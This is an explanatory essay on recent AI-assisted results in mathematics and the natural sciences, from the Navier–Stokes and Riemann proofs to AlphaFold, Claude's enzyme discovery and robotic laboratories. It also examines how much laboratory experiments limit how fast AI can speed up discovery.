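On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 percent, but the real rate depends on how OpenAI chose the problems and the results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of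 ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so it is hard to tell how much help the model had.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had published about half of the results without full verification.

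Mathematicians have checked only some of the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a proof verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified results first. That would have been sensible, because those results are much more reliable than the others, and later manuscripts can inherit an undetected mistake.

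### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the smoothness can break down.

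Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a group of 10,000 AI agents had found a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, and that a check in the proof assistant Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the work took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, and that writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The flow in the proof has a smooth external force acting on it, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI claims to have proved two of the Clay Institute's official versions of the problem. Three days after the announcement, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled", but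 that the institute's prize process was "deliberately unhurried".

People at OpenAI chose the problem and first set smaller groups of agents to work on easier ones. They had also heard a rumour that two researchers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem. A rumour like that contains no mathematics, but it helps people decide which problem to use 130 billion tokens on. Knowing which problems are within reach evidently helps a lot. After OpenAI announced ten other results in August, two older models could prove one of them in an ordinary chat, according to a report that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

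Infobae reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for rushing the announcement without citing earlier work properly. Poor citation makes it harder to tell which of the proof's ideas were new. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worried that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set off a huge AI effort. If they did, future models would have less to learn from.

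### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to any given point stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

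Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Experts had already examined that statement carefully. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. A mistake now seems very unlikely, although the Clay Institute won't consider awarding the prize until at least two years after publication.

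Alpöge and Claude collaborated on the proof. Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work produced over 250,000 pages, a rough indication of how much searching it took.

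Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared privately months earlier. If his proof is correct, a person could have solved the problem at about the same time without Claude. Mossel asks for this comparison, which is rarely possible. A correct proof by Masullo would weaken any claim that the problem was beyond human ability, though Claude's contribution would still be real.

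Alpöge and Buckmaster published a second proof on the same day, claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an external force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* added that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

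### Recombination or invention

Mathematicians disagree about how original such results are. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. But he calls the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other famous problems a "watershed moment". Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, calls the unit distance result a milestone, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes another mathematician who credits it with ingenious ideas.

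The distinction isn't sharp, because human mathematicians also mostly combine known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from copying a published solution to recombining known techniques, which can amount to real research. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would also be a recombination of known ideas. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Claude's important ideas came when it combined existing methods into a new way to prove the hypothesis.

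The difference hardly matters for the record claim, because a proof that nobody had written down is new even if a machine found it by recombination. It matters more for whether machines can invent concepts. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI system that had contributed a new principle or mathematical framework. The Riemann proof might contain one, but nobody can tell yet. Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand the argument, and he expects that a simpler proof will eventually make most of it unnecessary.

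James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99 percent sure that the proof was correct, said that what many mathematicians had really wanted was to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to somebody who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books, and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

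In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it. This proof of the Riemann hypothesis is immediately useful because many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption. But until people read the proof, it can't give them ideas for the next problem.

People also posed all of these famous problems. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it. Models must already find some lemmas themselves, since a long proof needs many that nobody has supplied. Choosing a question that other mathematicians would spend decades on is a different skill, and neither Lean nor a scoring program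 can test it.

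## What AI has discovered in the natural sciences

No program can check a claim about a protein or a crystal the way Lean checks a proof. Unless existing measurements settle the question, somebody has to make new ones. So when an AI system gets credit for a discovery in biology or chemistry, it matters how much came from existing measurements, how much from reasoning and how much from new experiments.

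### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order. AlphaFold 2, the version that made it famous, dates from 2020.

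AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species. Suppose position 20 in the chain usually carries a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in some species both charges have flipped. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a flip at only one would have broken the attraction. A neural network combines many clues like this in a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It also compares pairs that share a position. If 20 is close to 75 and 75 is close to 130, then 20 can't be far from 130. Another part of the network places the atoms in space, and the result goes back through the network several more times. AlphaFold also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

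John Jumper and his colleagues trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists have been adding to since 1971. They also had an earlier version predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, and trained the final version on the predictions the earlier one was confident about. Training on these predictions worked even though no laboratory had checked them.

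The best test of AlphaFold was a 2020 competition to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. These structures were not in AlphaFold's training data, so it had to infer them from the data it did have. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins, more than 1,000 for every measured structure in the training data.

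Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised collection of data, which took decades to build. AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It made confident predictions for only 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, although many of the others belong to regions with no fixed shape. It also tends to give a single shape for proteins that switch between several, and it often predicts nearly the same shape for a healthy protein and for one that a mutation has ruined. Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

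Programs cannot yet reliably predict the effects of mutations, so better data have to come from the laboratory. Troitsky Variant's *Собрать и объяснить* (2026) describes a project on ΦX174, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome has 5,386 letters, so 16,158 single-letter substitutions are possible. Researchers measured the effects of all of them and compared the results with the predictions of the best programs.

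### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025, Google announced the AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents built on its Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, rates them the way chess players are rated, and combines and revises the best ones.

Its best-known result concerns a puzzle that José Penadés and Tiago Costa had studied for years at Imperial College London. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which travel between cells inside particles resembling a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. A bacteriophage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium. Most tails fit only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the researchers had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species.

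The laboratory had found, but not yet published, that a cf-PICI makes its own head and can attach it to tails from different bacteriophages, and that the tail determines which species the cf-PICI can enter. The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem without the answer. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was essentially the same as the laboratory's finding.

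New Scientist reported that earlier papers had already revealed much of this. In 2023, Penadés's team had published a paper whose title said that these elements steal tails from bacteriophages, and the co-scientist had access to it. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from bacteriophages that infect other species. Penadés said that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system put together.

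The co-scientist made the same kind of inference as Swanson did about fish oil. Its ranking is more impressive than the idea, because it put the right answer first, while older programs for finding such connections ranked fish oil far down their lists. But its question was much narrower, and its developers could choose which successes to announce. Humans made all the new measurements. Without them, nobody would have known that the first of the five hypotheses was right, since the other four also seemed plausible.

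In another project, the co-scientist suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested three of them on lab-grown liver tissue, and two reduced the scarring. Neither of the two drugs Peltz chose himself did. Here the hypothesis did come before the experiment. However, another researcher told New Scientist that the drugs the system identified were already well known to act against fibrosis. Five drugs are also too few to compare Peltz's judgement with the system's.

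### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, narrowing more than 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20.

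One agent loaded the DNA next to an odd group of reverse transcriptases and read it directly as a string of letters. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that its instructions mentioned undescribed partner genes but not repeats. But the agent noticed that a short sequence recurred at regular intervals, and called the region "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as strange repeats in bacterial DNA. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and it is now the basis of gene editing.

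Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs miss this kind of anomaly. These programs sort their results by features someone chose in advance. Human experts can't look through billions of sequences for everything else, but the agents evidently did some of that work.

The laboratory evidence is much more limited than the comparison with CRISPR suggests. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* says that Anthropic first reused data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by the bacteriophage SA1. The repeats produced many short RNAs, which according to SMARTmania made up as much as 8 percent of the RNA copied from the virus's DNA 15 minutes after infection. In its own new experiment, Anthropic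 put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also made the short RNAs.

This shows that cells copy the repeats into RNA, but it does not show what the RNA does. The team had not shown that the enzyme works. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, lacks the genes for the proteins that cut DNA in CRISPR, and the gaps between its repeats are several times as long as those in CRISPR. Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology, quoted in Salon's *AI hype promises miracles. That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026), said that ART resembled CRISPR in its architecture but that nothing showed it worked like CRISPR. Anthropic's announcement, as updated on 28 October, still described the function as unknown.

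A few days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the short RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded to Claude drafts of his dissertation and of papers about the enzymes.

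Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access them. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He favors the explanation that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the discovery was independent or drew on Mestre's drafts. Both groups used the same 2022 data, but this is only weak evidence of a leak, because anyone checking whether the repeats made RNA would have looked for existing data from an infection, and there can't be many such datasets for viruses like these. The agents' transcripts show that one agent noticed the repeats in the raw DNA, and Yoon and colleagues traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond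 to repeated DNA. Both findings support an independent discovery, but a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts might also be more likely to pick out such a region. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything would be a better test, although an older model might fail because it was weaker.

It is easier to establish that people directed the work. They chose the enzyme family and told Claude to look at neighbouring genes. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists or other experts in the field, and that its lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considered it a real shift that Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data.

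If Claude had no access to the drafts, it found something that wasn't described in anything it had read, which counts against the record claim. The case would not show that Claude can find things people can't, because Mestre's group had already made the same finding. Claude's advantage would be speed, but its 21 hours aren't comparable with the group's four years, since the group presumably spent much of that time on other work.

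### The A-Lab and its 41 materials

In November 2023, a team at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had tried to make 58 new inorganic materials in 17 days and succeeded with 41. The targets came from computer calculations, some by Google DeepMind, that predicted which crystals should be stable.

For each target, models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, then fired X-rays at the product. Other models compared the resulting pattern with the one the target should give. If the product contained too little of the target, the system used what it had learned about the reactions to propose another recipe. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 reported successes, and the revised recipes produced the other six. The laboratory tried 355 recipes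 in all, and 37 percent yielded their target.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results with colleagues and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns poor and thought that about two thirds of the supposed successes were known disordered materials.

The objection about disorder shows how a calculation can make an old material look new. Suppose a crystal contains equal amounts of two metals. The metals alternate in fixed positions in the ordered version, while each position holds one or the other at random in the disordered version. The calculations assumed perfect order, so they treated the ordered version as a separate material. But at furnace temperatures, the atoms often mix. The two versions have the same composition and nearly the same X-ray pattern, except that the ordered one should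 show extra weak peaks. If those peaks are missing, the robot has probably made the known, disordered material.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns more carefully, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That defence is fair for the robotics, since the A-Lab made and tested hundreds of samples with little human help. It does not support the claim of novelty, which depended on the pattern analysis, the least reliable step.

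The same problem has come up since. In January 2025, Microsoft reported that MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties, had designed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and that a laboratory had made it. The product was disordered, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it was identical to a material published in 1972, which was also in the model's training data. So a successful measurement doesn't establish that a result is new. Somebody also has to search the literature thoroughly, as with the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 had supposedly solved.

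### Laboratories that models direct

The A-Lab worked towards a fixed list of targets. In more recent projects, a model tries to improve some measured quantity by choosing which experiment to run next. This is close to reinforcement learning with a verifier, except that each check uses chemicals and time.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one such project, which aimed to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, chemicals and DNA. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software checked that the robots could carry them out, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them and returned the results. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures. The cost of the test protein fell about 40 percent, from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422.

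The previous best recipe came from human researchers, and GPT-5 could read recent papers during the project, but the 36,000 results were new. People set the goal, loaded the chemicals and helped to improve the procedure. How much the model's reasoning added is less clear, because a conventional optimisation program might also have found a cheaper mixture in that many tries. The result came from one protein and one type of extract, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

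CRESt, a system that Ju Li's group at MIT presented in September 2025, searched for a better catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a simple salt. It had to choose its experiments carefully. If a catalyst can contain up to eight elements, and the amount of each varies in steps of 5 percent, there are 888,030 possible recipes. CRESt tested more than 900 over three months, about 0.1 percent of that number.

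CRESt used published papers and databases to describe each catalyst recipe before testing it, placing recipes expected to behave alike near each other. It then narrowed the search to the differences that seemed to matter most. It chose the next recipe using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that weighed how well a recipe was likely to perform against how much the test would reveal. Robots made the catalysts and ran about 3,500 electrical tests, and the system used the results to adjust its search. The best catalyst used eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Li called CRESt an assistant to researchers, not a replacement for them.

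In both projects, people chose a quantity that a machine could measure quickly and that was worth improving. Running such a loop on ART would be much harder, because nobody knows what ART does, so nobody knows what to measure.

Other developers are making it easier for models to order experiments. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, lets people and AI agents submit designs online to its automated laboratory, which makes and measures the proteins. This removes much of the manual work between a design and its result. But Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots were not close to doing the awkward, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Most biology research includes many such tasks.

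### What the reasoning saved

Better reasoning has replaced new measurements mainly where people had already made many similar ones. A biologist who needs the rough shape of an ordinary protein can now often use AlphaFold's prediction instead of growing a crystal. AlphaFold was trained on the measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, and most other questions in biology, such as what an unfamiliar enzyme does in an infected cell, have no comparable collection of data.

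Where data are scarcer, the models have helped people choose what to test. In a counterpart to the project on ΦX174, also published in 2026, a model trained on DNA wrote new versions of the virus's whole genome. Troitsky Variant reports that 16 of the nearly 300 versions tested in the laboratory were viable, a success rate of about 5 percent. Heavily altered genomes chosen at random would almost never work, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about which changes the virus tolerates. It could not predict which versions would work, so the laboratory had to test them all.

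These genomes also depended heavily on the existing record. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the method to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then giving it the opening lines. On this view, the model was mostly reproducing a virus from its training data. This is a good objection to calling the viruses novel, but it doesn't explain away the 16 successes, because a genome can be close to a known one and still contain combinations of changes that nobody had tested.

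Choosing better experiments makes discoveries more likely. A laboratory that can test 300 designs will probably find one that works if the success rate is one in 20, but almost certainly won't if it is one in 10,000. But a laboratory can't test hypotheses as fast as models can now produce them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that designing a protein to bind to a chosen target used to take months of computation and screening. Models have made design much faster, but laboratory testing still takes weeks.

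## Why experiments limit the pace of discovery, and by how much

Long before any model could design a protein, Kevin Kelly expected laboratories to become the slow part of science. In a 2008 post on The Technium, he predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a superintelligence appeared. He contrasted this with another forecast, in which the superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computers and works out how artificial proteins fold within hours. It then emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later a courier brings a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines.

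Kelly calls forecasts like this one "thinkism". Nobody fully knows how cells age, and he argues that no reader of the scientific literature could work it out, however clever, because the necessary data don't exist yet. He says the same about curing cancer. He also argues that no one could review every past nuclear experiment and come up with a working fusion reactor in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which don't run any faster.

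Kelly gives little evidence for the claim about reading, and Swanson's work on fish oil shows that the literature sometimes contains more than its readers have noticed. *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, gives older examples, in which people lacked an idea more than they lacked data. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented one flew in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody used them to discover cells until 1665.

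In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another post on The Technium, Kelly adds that IQ is overrated in science and that imagination and persistence often matter more. This may be true of scientists, but it's a poor argument against a machine, which could keep repeating a failed experiment all year. Kelly and the people he criticises disagree about speed, so the useful question is how much faster science could go.

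### What a faster thinker saves

Suppose a project takes ten years, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for results. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, it takes less than two days, and the project still takes five years. In general, if thinking takes up a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

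However large $s$ gets, the overall speedup can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. A project that spends half its time on thinking can become at most twice as fast, and one that spends 90 percent can become at most ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement to their book. They describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip becomes only 2.5 times as fast. They object to treating the hour in the shop as fixed, because a better thinker might need fewer experiments, or different ones.

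Anthropic's chief executive takes a position between theirs and Kelly's. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a certain rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
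- Some data don't exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set others, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually get around some of these limits, for instance by developing cell cultures that replace animal experiments. He guesses that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By the formula, a tenfold gain is possible only if at most a tenth of biologists' current time is waiting that nobody can shorten or avoid. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

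His evidence is that most progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, and that cleverer researchers could have made many of these discoveries sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The same few people also tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. The CRISPR case is persuasive, but the repeated successes are weaker evidence because a scientist with one famous discovery gets more money, better equipment and better students.

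### Ways round a slow experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to avoid waiting for experiments, such as looking for the answer in existing data or using what is already known to build a simulation. They point out that robots sometimes learn to move entirely in simulation. That works because engineers understand the mechanics of a robot arm very well. Nobody understands a human cell nearly as well. And when two causal explanations fit the existing data equally well, reanalyzing those data won't show which is correct.

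A reasoner can also find a quicker test that is equally reliable, or run many quick, unreliable ones at the same time. Suppose a test on cells in a dish takes three days and is right about a drug 80 percent of the time. If 21 laboratories each run such a test and their errors are independent, the majority result is right 99.9 percent of the time, still within three days. But if the test is wrong because a dish has no liver to break the drug down, all 21 laboratories will make the same mistake.

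Better equipment is another possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug the AI wants to test, and another that takes instructions by radio. Nobody has built anything like the radio-controlled bacterium, and developing it would take experiments too.

Sometimes a designer can skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true. An engineer who doesn't know whether the soil under a bridge will bear 10 tonnes or 20 can design for 10. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the builders of the GPS satellites similarly allowed for Einstein's theory being right or wrong. This approach works well when preparing for both possibilities takes few extra resources. It is rarely possible in medicine, because a patient can't safely take ten rival drugs at once.

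Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and improved methods did most of the mapping in the last two years. This shows that people can remove a bottleneck, but that it may take them years. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 made the whole project about 15 percent faster. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation went three or four times as fast in the Second World War as in a similar period before it, though it calls this number subjective. Engineers had also begun work on radar and jet engines before the war.

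### The eclipse of 1919

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to argue that science can often advance without waiting for a test. They write that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, and that the delay didn't hold up any real progress.

Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, and British astronomers photographed the eclipse that tested it on 29 May 1919, so the gap was three and a half years, not eight. Yudkowsky and Soares probably counted from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight. But his 1911 prediction was 0.875 arcseconds, half of what the finished theory predicts (Will 2014, *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*).

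Astronomers tried to test the earlier figure. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (Crispino and Paolantonio, 2020) describes an expedition from Argentina to Brazil in October 1912, which met more than four days of intermittent rain. In August 1914, teams went to Crimea and Ukraine, but clouds and the outbreak of the First World War prevented them from measuring the deflection. A successful measurement in either year would have contradicted Einstein's figure.

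According to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019), the flawed equations that Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 gave the same low value. With clear skies and good photographs in 1914, Einstein might have realized that those equations were wrong a year or so before he gave them up. Nobody can know whether he would have, but the missing data may well have delayed him.

The tests that did take place settled less than is often believed. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. American astronomers photographed an eclipse in June 1918, and in July 1919 they reported no bending. The British team in Brazil measured 1.98 arcseconds, give or take 0.12. Arthur Eddington's team on the island of Principe measured 1.60, give or take 0.31, from only two usable photographs. Measurements from later eclipses ranged from three quarters of the predicted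 value to one and a half times that value. Will writes that physicists had no true measurement of gravity's effect on the frequency of light until 1960.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case about Mercury, whose orbit Einstein's theory had already explained. They argue that explaining old data earns little credit mainly because people cheat by adjusting a theory until it fits. Einstein's theory had nothing to adjust, so a careful reasoner should have counted Mercury in its favour immediately. Their suggestions for a faster test are less helpful. Clocks on satellites would show the effect within a day, but physicists in 1915 would have had to develop spaceflight first.

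### Twenty years, ten weeks or one week

A simple case shows how much time a better choice of experiments can save. A chemist wants to know the highest temperature at which an enzyme still works. The answer could be any of 1,024 oven settings, and each test takes a week. If she starts at the lowest setting and goes up one at a time, she may need 1,023 weeks, or nearly 20 years.

If she starts in the middle instead, the result rules out half of the settings. Each later test, in the middle of the settings that remain, rules out half of those. She has the answer after ten weeks, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and has saved up to 19 years without buying anything.

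To go faster she needs more ovens. With 31 of them, she can divide the range into 32 blocks of 32 settings in the first week and find the right setting within the right block in the second. With 1,023 ovens, she can try every dividing point at once and finish in one week. In general, $r$ rounds of $m$ tests can distinguish

$$(m+1)^r$$

possible answers. Going from ten weeks to two takes 62 tests instead of 10, and going from two weeks to one takes 1,023. Robotic laboratories may make so many tests affordable, but no arrangement of them gets below a week.

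Combining tests can also save equipment. Suppose the chemist has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium. She numbers them from 0 to 1,023, writes each number as ten binary digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten mixtures in the same week. Each digit of the active compound's number is 1 if the corresponding mixture kills the bacterium and 0 if it doesn't, so the ten results identify the compound. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of experiment in mind when they suggest running many tests at once and untangling the results afterwards.

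Both methods require the chemist to know certain things already. Halving the range fails if the enzyme stops working at some middle temperatures and starts again at higher ones. The mixtures give a wrong number if two compounds work, or if one compound blocks another. A better reasoner might know more often when these methods are safe to use. But scientists have long used both, so a superintelligence would gain a factor of 100 only where people still test one setting after another.

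### Trials that wait for the patient

A chemist might use a better instrument to do in an hour what takes a week in an oven, but biological processes are much harder to speed up. A mouse takes about three weeks to develop in the womb and two or three years to grow old. If an anti-ageing drug needs ten improvements, and each depends on how long the last group of mice lived, the mouse experiments will take at least 20 years.

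A reliable early sign of ageing would greatly speed up research on lifespan, because researchers could measure it after a few months instead of waiting for deaths. Amodei thinks it may be what the field needs most. But a drug could change a chemical in the blood without slowing ageing, so researchers would have to show that a drug which improves the sign also makes people live longer. The only direct way to check is to wait and see how long people who take the drug live.

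Detecting rare side effects takes many patients. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of producing no cases. The trial would need about 30,000 people for a 95 percent chance of at least one case. A company could enrol them all at once, but if the harm takes five years to appear, monitoring them for a month will not reveal it.

Drug trials therefore take a long time, and most drugs fail them. For 2011 to 2020, the American trade association BIO reported an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval. Of the drugs that entered trials, 7.9 percent were eventually approved. Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group, took 2.3 years, and 52 percent of drugs passed. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years, and 29 percent passed. Phase 3, which makes large comparisons, took 3.3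 years, and 58 percent passed. Regulatory review took another 1.3 years.

Better reasoning could probably help most by lowering the failure rate. Doubling the share of drugs that pass phase 2 would roughly double the number of approved drugs without shortening any trial. Regulatory review and patient recruitment could also take less time.

Better drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei points out that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a drug raises survival from 50 to 55 percent, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it raises survival from 50 to 90 percent, they need only about 20 in each group. Finding 40 patients takes far less time than finding 3,200, though doctors still have to follow each patient for as long.

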